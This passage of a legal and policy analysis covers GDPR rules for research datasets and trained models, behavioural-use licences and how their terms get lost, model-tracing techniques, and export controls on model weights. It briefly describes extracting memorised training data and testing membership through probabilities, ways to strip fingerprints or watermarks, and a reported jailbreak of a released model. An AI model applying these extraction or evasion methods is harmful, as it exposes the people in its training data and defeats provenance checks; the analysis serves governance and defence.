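The length of storage is another difficulty. Researchers may keep data for future studies in a foreseeable area, but the EDPB does not accept storage for unspecified research. Keeping a dataset online indefinitely for anyone who might find it useful comes close to that.

The EDPB describes an education agency that gives researchers structured access to a dataset of pupils' data, which its legal task includes sharing with them. Applicants must submit a research plan and have the right qualifications. Staff on approved projects sign confidentiality agreements and work remotely in a secure environment, from which they can download only aggregated results that contain no personal data.

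Suppose an advertising firm downloads the posts to learn which expressions appeal to people from the region and to send the authors advertisements. The firm chose these purposes itself, so it is the controller of its copy. Its analysis resembles the retailer's and would not count as research. The firm needs its own legal basis and must tell the authors within a month that it holds their data, unless an exception applies. If an author objects to direct marketing, the firm must stop using that person's data for it.

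Lawyers can disagree about whether the firm also has to carry out the compatibility test. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier read the GDPR as not requiring it to, but the EDPB's draft suggests otherwise. The draft says that neither the giver nor the receiver needs the test when the receiver does research, and there would be little reason to mention the receiver if it never needed the test.

If the test applies, the firm would probably fail it. Studying a dialect has no real link with selling products, and the authors have no relationship with the firm. A dialect can reveal where someone grew up and sometimes their ethnic origin, and the open download came with no safeguards. If the test doesn't apply, the firm must still weigh the authors' interests if it relies on legitimate interest, and much the same facts count against it.

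An authority could order the firm to delete the posts and fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The GDPR also applies to a firm outside the EU that offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there, although collecting a fine abroad is harder. The GDPR does not apply to purely personal activity, so a hobbyist who downloads the posts to read at home may have no duties under it.

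Someone first has to notice what the firm is doing. An author may not know that the dataset exists, and the institute has no list of people who downloaded it. If the institute has to erase a post at an author's request, it must also take reasonable steps to tell other controllers about the request. In practice it could put a notice on the download page, but the firm has no reason to visit that page again. The institute can refuse some requests if erasure would seriously impair its research, but the firm cannot use that exception for its advertising.

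### Removing the names

The institute could delete the usernames before publishing and hope that this makes the posts anonymous. If the posts were anonymous, the GDPR would no longer limit what the firm did with them. But if the posts are published word for word, the firm could paste a sentence into a search engine and find its author.

Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), another consultation draft, data about people is anonymous only if the likelihood of identifying them is insignificant. The same data can be anonymous for one holder but not for another. If a hospital sends excerpts from patient records to an independent research institute that has no means of identifying the patients, the excerpts may be anonymous for the institute, while they remain personal data for the hospital.

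Publication makes anonymity harder to achieve because the assessment of whether people can be identified then covers everyone who can get the data. The EDPB cites a case in which the EU's Court of Justice, deciding whether a press release contained personal data, took into account the skills of the investigative journalists who would read it. Depending on the circumstances, the relevant recipients can also include unethical companies, foreign intelligence agencies and criminals. A recipient who lacks the skill to identify anyone may be able to hire someone who has it.

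A licence that forbids users to identify the authors would not help much. The EDPB does not treat a contractual ban as a legal prohibition, because the parties can change or ignore it. Such a clause can only support technical measures. Even a ban in legislation may not be enough if there is evidence that nobody enforces it or that people have broken it in similar situations.

Anonymous data can also become personal again if new techniques make identification realistic, and whoever processes it from then on is accountable under the GDPR. The EDPB recommends periodically reassessing the likelihood of identification.

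In *EDPS v SRB*, the Court of Justice held that a controller that collects data directly from people must tell them who will receive it, even if the data would be anonymous for the recipient, because the duty arises when the data is collected. A hospital that records its patients' voices would therefore have to tell them if it planned to share the recordings, even with a group that could not identify anyone.

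### A model trained on the posts

Suppose the institute uses the posts to train a language model that writes in the dialect, and publishes the weights instead of the posts. When it collects posts for this purpose, it should also follow the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft for private organisations. The recommended measures include defining precisely what to collect, leaving out websites that clearly oppose scraping, and replacing real data with synthetic data where feasible. The guidelines cover organisations that scrape the web themselves or contract someone else to do it, so they do not cover a firm that trains a model on a free dataset somebody else put online. The GDPR still applies to that firm's use of personal data.

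Since language models can memorise text, the institute's model might complete the opening words of a post exactly as the author wrote it. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which answers questions from the Irish authority, therefore rejects the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. For a model to be anonymous, two things must both be very unlikely:

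- that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model, including by probabilistic methods
- that someone could obtain such data by sending the model requests, whether or not they meant to.

The assessment must consider all means that the controller "or another person" is reasonably likely to use. Authorities decide case by case, starting with the developer's documentation. The developer can cite steps it took to collect less personal data, make people less identifiable or prevent extraction, as well as tests of how well the model resists attacks.

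If the dialect model fails either part, publishing the weights also publishes personal data. The institute is then responsible for the release, and an advertising firm that runs the model is a controller, much as it was when it downloaded the posts. If the model passes both parts, the GDPR does not apply to the weights.

### When the training was unlawful

Suppose the institute had no valid legal basis for using the posts. The EDPB considers three scenarios, which differ in who runs the model and whether it still contains personal data.

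The institute might run the model itself, for example in its spelling app, while the model still contains personal data. An authority would then have to examine whether training and running the model served separate purposes, and how far the lack of a legal basis for training affected the later use. The EDPB gives no general answer for this scenario.

If the advertising firm runs a model that still contains personal data, the authority should consider whether the firm properly checked that the developer had not trained it unlawfully. The check should cover where the data came from and whether an authority or a court has found an infringement, and it should be more thorough if the firm's use is riskier. A firm that gets the model from a download site depends on the institute's description of the data. If the description mentions social media posts and a dialect study, the firm knows what to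 ask about. Without a description, it will struggle to show that it checked properly.

The check concerns whether the training was lawful. A model can pass it and still be unsuitable for advertising, because the institute may have collected the posts lawfully but only for research. As long as the weights contain personal data, the arguments about compatibility apply to the model as they did to the dataset.

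In the third scenario, the institute trains the model unlawfully and then makes it anonymous. If the institute or the firm can show that running the model does not involve personal data, the GDPR does not apply to its operation, and the unlawful training should not affect the firm's later use of it. The institute remains responsible for the unlawful training.

The GDPR protects people by regulating information about them, so its purpose limitation rule covers personal data but not general knowledge gained from that data. A linguist who read posts in a dialect and learned which verbs it shortens could use that knowledge to write advertisements. The law treats an anonymous model in much the same way, even though a firm can run the model on thousands of people at once.

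When a developer protects people's privacy well enough to make a model anonymous, data protection law no longer limits what others do with it. People whose posts trained the model are safer from exposure, but they have no say if an advertiser uses it. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose purpose limitation for models to close this gap. A developer could even collect the data illegally, pay a fine and keep using the anonymous model, if it was worth more than the fine.

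If the firm runs the anonymous model on its customers' messages to guess where the customers come from, the GDPR applies to those messages. The EDPB considers that this new processing should not be unlawful merely because the model was trained unlawfully. The customers keep their own rights against the firm, but they cannot object that linguists built the model for another purpose.

### Testing weights that anyone can probe

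Open release affects the anonymity test because it changes what another person can reasonably do to the model. When a provider hosts a model, an authority could credit the provider for controls such as request limits and filters that block names or addresses, as long as they work.

None of this limits someone who has the weights. They can send the model as many requests as their computer can handle and run it without the provider's filters. They can also calculate the probability the model assigns to a particular post and compare it with the probabilities of similar sentences. An unusually high probability suggests that the post was in the training data. A hosted service may hide the numbers needed for this comparison. The EDPB's test covers probabilistic extraction, so an institute that tries only a few hundred ordinary questions before release has not tested enough.

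The draft on anonymisation supports the same conclusion. It lists "effective and permanent restrictions on access" to the data as a factor, and a public download has none. A licence term from the institute against extracting posts would carry little weight under the EDPB's reasoning. The firm could not necessarily call the weights anonymous just because its own staff don't know how to attack a model, since it could hire a specialist.

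A published model can still be anonymous, but only the safeguards already built into its weights count after release. It is more likely to be anonymous if the institute removed names and duplicate posts before training and used so many posts that none had much influence. A model that only estimates whether a text is in dialect has less opportunity to repeat a post than one that writes new text, though attackers may still be able to tell whether a particular post was in its training data.

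If someone finds a new extraction technique a year later, it will work on every copy that people have already downloaded, even if the institute publishes a corrected version. Those people would then hold personal data, probably without knowing it.

### Drafts and pending amendments

The two most relevant drafts, the EDPB's guidelines on research and on anonymisation, are not final. The consultation on the research guidelines closed on 25 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Data Protection Board closes consultation on guidelines* (2026). The EDPB accepted comments on the anonymisation guidelines until 30 October. Authorities can already apply the GDPR as the drafts describe, but the wording may change.

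The GDPR may change too. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. One amendment would have changed the definition of personal data, so that information would not necessarily be personal data for one holder just because someone else could identify the person. The advertising firm might then have found it easier to argue that the posts without usernames were not personal data in its hands.

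The member states resisted. The digital rights network EDRi, in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), welcomed an early compromise that appeared to drop the new definition of personal data and a proposed definition of scientific research. The research definition later returned in a paper from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments. This definition drew on the EDPB's guidelines, with similar requirements for independence, method, ethics and verifiable results. The paper also proposed stating in Article 5(1)(b) that research reuse needs no separate compatibility test. A later compromise from the Council of the EU (2026) added a paragraph on passing on or making available pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces the person's name.

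The governments announced their common position on 21 October 2026 in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the position keeps the existing definition of personal data. It would also let developers use sensitive data to train AI models, subject to safeguards. That would matter to the institute, because social media posts often reveal people's religion or politics.

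Critics of the compromise wanted more reform. In June, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) objected that much of the remaining reform had moved into non-binding recitals and EDPB guidance. If so, the wording of the EDPB's drafts will matter even more to anyone who publishes a dataset.

The European Parliament must agree its own position before negotiations on a final text can begin. For *Ranking* (2026), the Austrian privacy group noyb analysed more than 1,000 amendments members had proposed to the package's rules on data protection and electronic privacy.

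## Do licence conditions bind, and do people keep them?

If the hospital group makes its depression model anonymous, the GDPR no longer controls what other people do with the weights. The group can still publish the model under a licence that forbids insurers and recruiters from using it. The licence's effect depends on whom it legally binds and whether people who copy models follow the terms.

### How a behavioural-use licence works

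Behavioural-use licences forbid listed uses of a model, and many belong to a family called Responsible AI Licences (RAILs). *From RAIL to Open RAIL*, published by the initiative that promotes RAILs, defines them as including restrictions on behaviour.

The licence for BLOOM, a language model from the BigScience research project, forbids using it "to defame, disparage or otherwise harass others". McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, compare this clause with the equivalents for Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. All three cover harassment, but Meta's adds threats and bullying, and Google's adds content that encourages hatred.

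If only the first recipient had to obey these limits, they would stop applying after the first re-upload, so developers usually require recipients to pass the terms on. The Gemma licence, as quoted in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025), requires anyone who shares the model, or a model made from it, to give every recipient a copy of the agreement.

Giving recipients a copy of the licence is weaker than making them agree to it. Mitchell (2023), in *Open RAIL M Unclear*, suggested a stronger licence than Open RAIL-M, a widely used template for models. It would clearly require developers to bind their own users to the limits, enforce them and report suspected violations to the people whose work they had built on. It could also let people harmed by a forbidden use enforce the terms themselves. With the depression model, a rejected job applicant could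 then sue, and would have more reason to do so than the hospital.

Behavioural-use licences spread quickly. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) found that the share of licensed models on Hugging Face with RAIL licences rose from 1% in September 2022 to 24% in January 2024. Image generators were the most common kind of model with these licences, partly because Stable Diffusion came with one. The study's interviews with four developers suggest that people chose the licences because they wanted to share their work but worried about some of the uses. One developer said that writing a licence from scratch was "not our expertise".

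Later counts are lower and differ from each other. McDuff and colleagues (2025) studied 1.7 million models, of which almost 650,000 had a licence, and found behavioural-use licences on 12.1% of the licensed models. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorted the licences differently and put AI-specific ones at 19% in April 2025. The number of models with use limits was still growing, but developers were publishing permissively licensed models faster.

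Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 for *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*. They found an acceptable use policy for 21.2% of the models and a permissive licence, such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, for 61.4%.

Some developers combine a permissive licence with a separate usage policy. Alibaba publishes most of its Qwen models under Apache 2.0 and has also announced a usage policy, but neither the licence nor the models' description pages mention it. Apache 2.0 gives everyone broad rights without requiring them to accept other terms. Chae and colleagues argue that a separate policy conflicts with those rights, which often prevail. Alibaba's policy may therefore have less legal effect than Qwen's 19.2% share of their sample suggests.

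### Copyright infringement and breach of contract

Anyone who copies a copyrighted work without the owner's permission infringes, even if they never agreed to anything. An open-source licence gives everyone that permission on certain conditions, and the owner can sue anyone who ignores them. A contract binds only the people who accepted it, but it can cover things that copyright does not protect.

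Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that either route works well for AI models under US law. Even where copyright exists, courts distinguish between conditions, which limit the permission to copy, and covenants, which are promises about something else. Breaking a condition can be infringement, but breaking a covenant is only a breach of contract. To count as a condition, a term needs a close connection to the rights that copyright gives, such as copying and distribution.

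The duty to pass on the terms with each copy fits that description fairly well. A ban on harassment fits it less well, because it concerns what someone does after copying the model. The hospital's ban on insurers could have the same weakness. A court might treat the duty to pass on the terms as a copyright condition and the limit on purpose as only a promise.

Copyright in model weights is doubtful. US law requires a human author, and the US Copyright Office has refused protection for works whose details a machine decided. Developers choose the training data and methods, but the training process sets the weights. US law also excludes procedures and methods of operation from copyright, and weights are arguably instructions for turning inputs into outputs.

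The best argument for copyright in model weights is that courts protect compiled programs, which are also long strings of numbers that hardly anyone can read. Henderson and Lemley answer that a compiled program translates code that a person wrote, while nobody wrote the weights in any form. They also consider whether a developer could rely on copyright in the training data or in the software that runs the model, but developers rarely own the data, and users can run the weights with other software.

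A Munich court has taken seriously the idea that a model's weights can contain other people's copyrighted work. The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* reported that the court mostly sided with GEMA, a German music rights group that had accused OpenAI of reproducing the lyrics of nine songwriters. OpenAI replied that its models learn general patterns and do not store particular works. The ruling was not final at the time of the report. A developer who wanted to claim copyright in weights because they contain memorised text would have to argue the opposite of what OpenAI argued, which would help the songwriters' case.

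Contract law is more useful against someone who downloads from the official page. Meta asked people to accept its terms before downloading Llama, and most US courts would treat that as agreement. They are more sceptical of terms that appear only behind a link.

Suppose a start-up clicks to accept the hospital's licence, improves the depression model and uploads the new version without the licence. An insurer downloads it. The hospital can sue the start-up for breaking the agreement, if the start-up still exists and has money. The insurer never accepted the licence, so the hospital has no contract claim against it. The hospital could have a copyright claim against the insurer, because copyright does not depend on agreement, but only if copyright protects the weights and the ban on insurers counts as a condition of the licence.

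American contract claims can also fail because of preemption. Contracts fall under state law, and federal copyright law overrides state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. Courts disagree about when this defeats a contract claim. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court held that a simple agreement between two parties is not equivalent to copyright, and many courts follow it. In 2022 another appeals court rejected a claim by Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, that Google had breached the site's terms by copying its transcriptions. Genius did not own the copyright in the lyrics and could not use its terms to gain similar control over them.

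A developer without copyright in its weights would be in a similar position to Genius, at least where it tries to stop copying. Henderson and Lemley think courts are most likely to strike down terms that forbid building a competing model, and that some narrow terms on responsible use may survive. The hospital's limit looks more like a responsible-use term, since the hospital has no commercial interest in keeping insurers out. But a court might disagree, and rulings could differ between states.

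### What has reached the courts

No court appears to have enforced a behavioural-use clause against someone who downloaded an open-weight model. As of December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had tried, and in 2026 Chae and colleagues found no settled precedent on copyright in model weights. Meta asserted copyright over the leaked LLaMA files in takedown notices, but gave up once the model had spread and recipients began to contest the notices.

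Many people used open image generators to make sexual pictures of others without their consent, which the licences generally forbid. The developers could have afforded to sue some of them. Instead, the San Francisco City Attorney sued website owners who misused open models in this way, under California's consumer and competition law. The city did not need to show that anyone had accepted a licence or that copyright protected the weights.

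Disputes over purpose limits do reach court when both parties have signed the contract. Fastcase, a legal research company, licensed its data to Alexi, which makes AI tools for lawyers. According to Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025), Fastcase objected to Alexi's use of the data, ended the licence and sued for breach of contract, among other things. Alexi replied that the agreement was never meant to stop it from using the data as source material for its generative AI product. In December 2025, it asked the court to restore the arrangement while the case continued. Although Fastcase knew who had its data and roughly how Alexi was using it, the two companies still disagreed about which purposes the contract allowed.

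California's legislators have nevertheless relied on licences. The state's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, requires large providers to add hidden marks to content their systems generate. A provider that licenses a system to another company must require by contract that the company keep the marking function, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that the company has removed it. This could work if the company depends on the provider's service or support. With an open-weight model, it is uncertain whether the licence is binding, and the company would still have the file after the provider revoked it. Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislators to prohibit harmful uses directly.

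### How use limits disappear from copies

Many people who build on a model publish the result under a different licence. Laufer and colleagues collected the published descriptions of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and linked each one to the model it came from. The licence had changed in 14.98% of 320,065 such links. They then found an order of licences that fitted the direction of 84% of the changes. Gemma, Llama and RAIL licences were mostly at the start of the order. Permissive licences, and licences that require people to share their modifications on the same terms, were more common towards the end. People who replaced the Gemma licence most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which limits use.

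The 14.98% figure is an average across all kinds of licence, so it does not show how often use limits disappear. It also depends on what developers typed into the description, and some may have chosen the wrong label by accident. Carelessness is a less likely explanation for the direction of the changes, since random mistakes would go both ways. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers feel more pressure to be open than fear of being sued. They also found that a derived model's description page was about half as long as its parent's. A user who never sees the original terms has a better argument that they did not agree to them.

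Jewitt and colleagues followed models one step further, into software. They took the 9,112 models on Hugging Face with more than 20 "likes", searched GitHub for Python files that named them, and kept only files that loaded the model, not those that just mentioned it in a comment. This left 136,375 code repositories. They compared each repository's licence with the licence of the model it used, and flagged a violation in 35.5% of 362,424 links between models and repositories. Most of the flagged links were from a model with an AI-specific licence to a project with a permissive one. Only 0.4% of the links from a model with an AI-specific licence led to a project with a licence of the same kind.

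These numbers do not measure breaches of use limits, although they look like near-total disregard for them. The same study notes that developers can usually put their own code under another licence if they include the model's original terms. A programmer who publishes a short MIT-licensed script that fetches Llama from Hugging Face may not be passing on Llama at all, because anyone who runs the script gets the model from Hugging Face, with whatever terms Meta sets there. A project that packages the weights and drops their licence is a much clearer case of breach, but the licence on the code does not show which of these a project has done.

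The result also depends heavily on the rules for deciding which licences conflict. When Jewitt and colleagues applied the European Commission's compatibility rules to the same links, the violation rate fell to 3.2%. Those rules cover ordinary software and largely miss limits on use, so 3.2% probably underestimates how often terms are lost, while 35.5% probably overestimates it. Neither figure measures how many projects did something that a licence forbids, because a project can omit the Gemma terms and still use the model only for permitted purposes, such as summarising recipes.

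People drop licence documents even when the terms are easy to meet. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) covers only artefacts labelled with permissive licences, which mainly require people to keep the licence text and copyright notice. Of 4,077 models, 95.8% lacked the full licence text. Among applications built on models that supplied both the text and a notice, only 5.75% kept the notice. Yet 74.2% of the applications had complete licence documents for their own code.

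This makes it less likely that developers strip Llama's terms mainly to escape them. Many seem to treat a model as a component that they call by name, without considering that it has its own licence. Some of this could be fixed easily. Jewitt and colleagues calculated that choosing a different licence for the software would resolve 86.4% of the conflicts they found in 2025. Hugging Face could also copy a parent model's terms to derived models automatically, which would inform more people of the limits but would not make them comply.

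### Datasets that stayed in use after withdrawal

Withdrawing a dataset does little to stop its use. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) analysed nearly 1,000 papers that cited one of three collections of images of people. Two of the collections, Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M and Duke University's DukeMTMC, went offline in 2019 after criticism that they had helped to develop surveillance technology. Researchers kept using both. Copies remained available elsewhere, as did smaller or cleaned-up datasets that other groups had made from the originals.

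The purpose limit was also hard to trace from the data to the models. Microsoft had released MS-Celeb-1M for non-commercial research, but people published face recognition models trained on it, some under licences that allowed commercial use. It is hard to say whether they broke Microsoft's terms, because a licence might forbid commercial use of the photographs without clearly covering a model trained on them. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's rule for datasets would settle this by binding a model to the purpose set for its training data.

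A more recent audit by Jewitt and colleagues also linked datasets to the models trained on them. Only 20.7% of models trained on non-commercial datasets had a non-commercial licence. Share-alike terms require derived works to carry the same terms, but only 3.9% of models trained on share-alike datasets had a share-alike licence. As with the software projects, these figures cover licence labels, not how people used the models. For example, a university may train a model on non-commercial data for a study, label it MIT out of habit and never use it commercially.

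A company that later downloads the model sees only the MIT label. If it asks its lawyers whether commercial use is allowed, they will say yes unless they look for the training data. The original limit can therefore fail without anyone deliberately ignoring it. If the data's terms do extend to the model, choosing a better licence would not help, and the company would need a different model. Jewitt and colleagues found that relicensing could not resolve 14.2% of the conflicts between datasets and models.

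### Llama and Chinese military researchers

On 1 November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had adapted Llama for military use. Six authors from three institutions had described the work in a paper that June, and two of the institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army. They had further trained an early version of Llama, with 13 billion weights, for questions and conversations on military subjects. They called the result ChatBIT and meant it to help gather intelligence and support operational decisions.

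Meta's acceptable use policy forbids military use, and the company told Reuters that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised. It also played down the importance of one outdated model, given how much China was investing in AI. Reuters noted that Meta had few ways to enforce its policy because the models were public. To stop the use by suing, Meta would have had to find a court that could order a foreign army's researchers to stop, and then get them to obey.

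A few days later Meta announced that American government agencies and defence contractors could use Llama for national security. So the company objected to who was using the model for military work, which its list of forbidden purposes expressed poorly. An American contractor needed Meta's exception because an open breach could cause it trouble with customers, lawyers and public contracts, whereas the Chinese researchers went ahead without one.

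The case is clear evidence that someone broke the terms, but weaker evidence of military benefit. The paper described a research model trained on a small collection of military dialogues, and public reporting did not establish that any unit had used it. The breach came to light only because the researchers named Llama in a publication. A laboratory that kept its work secret, or a company that renamed the model, would not have appeared in the news or in the GitHub audits, which cover public code. The known breaches are therefore a minimum, and nobody has a good estimate of how many others there are.

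The studies also don't count uses that a licence prevented. If an insurer's lawyers read the hospital's terms and advised against using the depression model, nothing would appear on GitHub. Large firms could be careful about licences even if hobbyists often lose the licence text, and for this model the firms matter more.

Researchers could look for this effect directly by asking companies which models their lawyers had rejected and why, or by comparing companies' use of similar models with different licences. They could start with DeepSeek, which, as McDuff and colleagues note, put use limits on its V3 model and then released R1 under the MIT licence. If regulated firms adopted R1 in fields where V3's licence forbade use and they had avoided V3, that would suggest that the limits had deterred them. But R1 also had new abilities and far more publicity, which could also explain the difference.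 McDuff and colleagues did not test this. They measured how many developers attach limits, and called for tools to find out whether users obey them.

### Tracing a model to its source

A developer who suspects a breach first has to show that its model is in the suspect's system. Several techniques can help, and they differ in what the investigator needs to use them.

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
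|---|---|---|
| Model fingerprint | Before release, the developer trains the model to give an unusual answer to a secret phrase, and later sends that phrase to the suspect's system | The suspect can filter inputs or train the answer away, and the developer reveals the secret by using it as proof |
| Provenance test | The investigator compares the suspect's weights with the original, or compares their answers to many prompts with those of unrelated models | Comparing weights requires a copy of the suspect's file, and heavy retraining weakens both comparisons |
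| Output watermark | The model favours certain words or image patterns according to a secret key, which lets the developer recognise its outputs | A user who runs the weights can often switch the watermark off, and rewriting the text can remove it |
| Dataset watermark | The publisher slightly alters some of the data, so that a model trained on it reacts measurably differently to the altered examples | Cleaning the data can remove the marks, and nobody can add marks to copies already in circulation |

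Some of these methods have worked in experiments. Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, trained 11 language models to give set answers to secret phrases, and the answers survived further training. For datasets, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2020), in *Radioactive Data*, could detect with high confidence that someone had trained an image classifier on their marked pictures, even when these made up only 1% of the training set. A mark is less likely to survive an opponent who knows about the method than ordinary retraining. Statistical comparisons also produce false matches, so an investigator should test many unrelated models before accusing anyone.

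These tools are often hardest to use for the people who need them most. McDuff and colleagues ran an online licence generator for 14 months, and people created more than 300 licences with it. Many users came from universities or small organisations, which may struggle to find out how others use their work. McDuff and colleagues suggest a public forum where anyone could report a suspected violation. That would catch visible misuse, such as a website that sells fake nude pictures.

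A fingerprint match shows where a model came from, but not what it is used for. Suppose the hospital sends its secret phrase to an insurer's telephone service and gets the planted answer. The insurer could be using the model to reject applicants flagged as depressed, to offer callers counselling, or to study whether the model works, and the fingerprint would be the same. A research-only licence is even harder to check this way, because a company can run the same weights in its laboratory and in its product.

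For some clauses, the model's output is evidence of a breach. If a watermark links a harassing image to a model whose licence forbids harassment, the image shows both the source and the breach. Decisions about people rarely leave such evidence, because an applicant sees only a price or a rejection. To prove the purpose, the hospital would need the insurer's internal records or an employee willing to talk. Unlike a regulator, a private licensor usually has to sue to get such records, and needs enough evidence to persuade a court to order disclosure.

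## Can export controls reach a published model?

Meta could do little when Chinese military researchers adapted Llama, since its main remedy was to sue them over a licence. Governments can use export controls, which bind people whether or not they have agreed to a licence. In the United States, a deliberate violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. Export controls also depend partly on what an item is for, so they are an old kind of purpose-limited permission. But American controls mostly stop applying to software and technology after publication.

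### Four reasons to need a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the main American controls on dual-use items through the Export Administration Regulations. These regulations are based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and cover goods, software and "technology", meaning the information needed to develop, produce or use an item. An exporter may need a licence for any of four reasons.

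| Reason | What triggers it | Whether purpose matters |
|---|---|---|
| Listed item | The item fits an entry on the Commerce Control List, and the entry covers the destination | Usually not |
| End use or end user | The exporter knows that the item is for a use such as missiles, chemical weapons or certain countries' military intelligence, or for an organisation that BIS has blacklisted | Yes |
| "Is informed" letter | BIS writes to a company that a particular export now needs a licence | Depends on the letter |
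| Deemed export | Someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there | Not by itself, because the person's nationality decides |

Suppose a Californian developer has trained a model to find security flaws and kept the weights private. If BIS lists such weights, the developer needs a licence to send them to a country the entry covers, even for harmless research. If BIS does not, the developer can send them to most customers, but not to one it knows is a Chinese military intelligence unit.

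BIS can also send the developer a private "is informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that BIS has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. The letters often come before a public rule.

If a developer gives weights on the list to a Chinese engineer who works in its San Francisco office on a temporary visa, the law treats this as an export to China. It would not if the engineer had a green card, because permanent residents do not count as foreign.

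### The published exclusion

Section 734.7 of the regulations takes published technology and software out of their scope. Unclassified material counts as published when the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and posting it on an open website is enough. Publishers generally don't need to ask BIS for permission first.

The exclusion for published models removes them from the end-use rules as well as from the control list. A developer that posts its weights on Hugging Face does not need a licence when a military intelligence unit downloads them, although it would have needed one to email that unit the same file before publishing it. The Chinese researchers who adapted Llama therefore probably caused no export violation by downloading it, if Meta had publicly released the version they used. Under the GDPR, by contrast, a company that downloads personal data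 takes on duties of its own.

A model released under a behavioural-use licence probably still counts as published, because the licence limits what people do with the model but lets them pass on copies. The first LLaMA is a harder case. Meta approved each recipient, so the weights were not published in February 2023. After the leak anyone could download them, but Meta still forbade people to share them, and it is unclear from Section 734.7 whether a leaked file counts as published.

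### The encryption precedent

The US government has tried to control published code before. In 1991 people began sharing Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP over the internet, and federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years on suspicion of exporting it illegally. They dropped the case in January 1996. By then MIT Press had printed the program's source code as a book, which anyone could legally take abroad. Volunteers in Europe later scanned a printed edition and rebuilt the program from it.

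When the Commerce Department took over these controls at the end of 1996, it wrote an exception into the exclusion for published material, so encryption software stayed controlled even after publication. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein, who wanted to post his own encryption code, had already sued. In 1999 a panel of federal appeals judges held that the licensing scheme violated the First Amendment. The court withdrew that opinion to hear the case again, but in January 2000 the government changed the rules and let people post encryption source code if they notified the government by email.

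The exclusion for published material is therefore a regulation that BIS can amend. BIS did so again in 2020 for files that let a machine make a gun. But the encryption exception did not stop the software from spreading, and the government dropped the exception before any court had issued a final ruling on it. Model weights are far too large to print in a book, but LLaMA's weights spread by torrent in the model's first week.

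### The 2025 control on model weights

*The Open-Weight Paradox*, a forum essay, describes how the Biden administration put model weights under export controls for the first time in January 2025, in a rule that also covered advanced chips. The new control, ECCN 4E091, applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but exempted any model whose developer had published the weights.

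BIS exempted open-weight models from the rule because it judged that their economic benefits outweighed their risks at that time, though it left itself room to reconsider. Reddie gives a practical reason for the exemption, which is that nobody can contain a model's worldwide distribution after publication. The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the strongest open-weight model, since a foreign buyer could download something better. Each stronger open release would therefore have freed more closed models from control.

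The entry never took practical effect. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. When the Commerce Department wanted to restrict a model a year later, it had no usable list entry that covered models.

### The European exemptions

The EU's Regulation 2021/821 also has a list of controlled items and end-use rules. Its controls on listed technology do not apply to information "in the public domain" or to "basic scientific research". The public-domain exemption resembles the American exclusion because it covers technology and software that people may pass on without restrictions other than copyright.

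American and EU export controls differ more on research. American law exempts fundamental research, defined mainly as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and on which they have accepted no secrecy. The EU exempts basic research only if it seeks new knowledge of fundamental principles and is not directed mainly at a practical goal. A university that trains a model to find software flaws and intends to publish everything fits the American exemption better than the European one.

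European law is also less clear on whether the first publication needs a licence. In 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier announced that he had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. The Dutch government required an export licence before he sent his paper to the American journal *Science*. Fouchier got the licence, but his employer went to court over whether he had needed it. In 2013 a Dutch court sided with the government, reasoning that the work had a practical aim and that the paper contained information not yet in the public domain. An appeals court set the judgment aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, which left the question open. If the 2013 reasoning is right, the public domain exemption does not cover a scientist who first uploads a listed model, though it covers everyone who then downloads it.

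The EU has no equivalent of the American deemed export based on citizenship. Its definition of an export includes making software or technology available electronically to people outside the EU, so the test is mainly where the recipient is.

### The directive of 12 June 2026

Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the public and restricted versions of the same model, a researcher at Amazon found a jailbreak in Fable. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reported it to officials, who worried that criminals could use the jailbreak for cyberattacks, according to Reddie. On 12 June, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter requiring a licence to give any foreign national, anywhere, access to either model.

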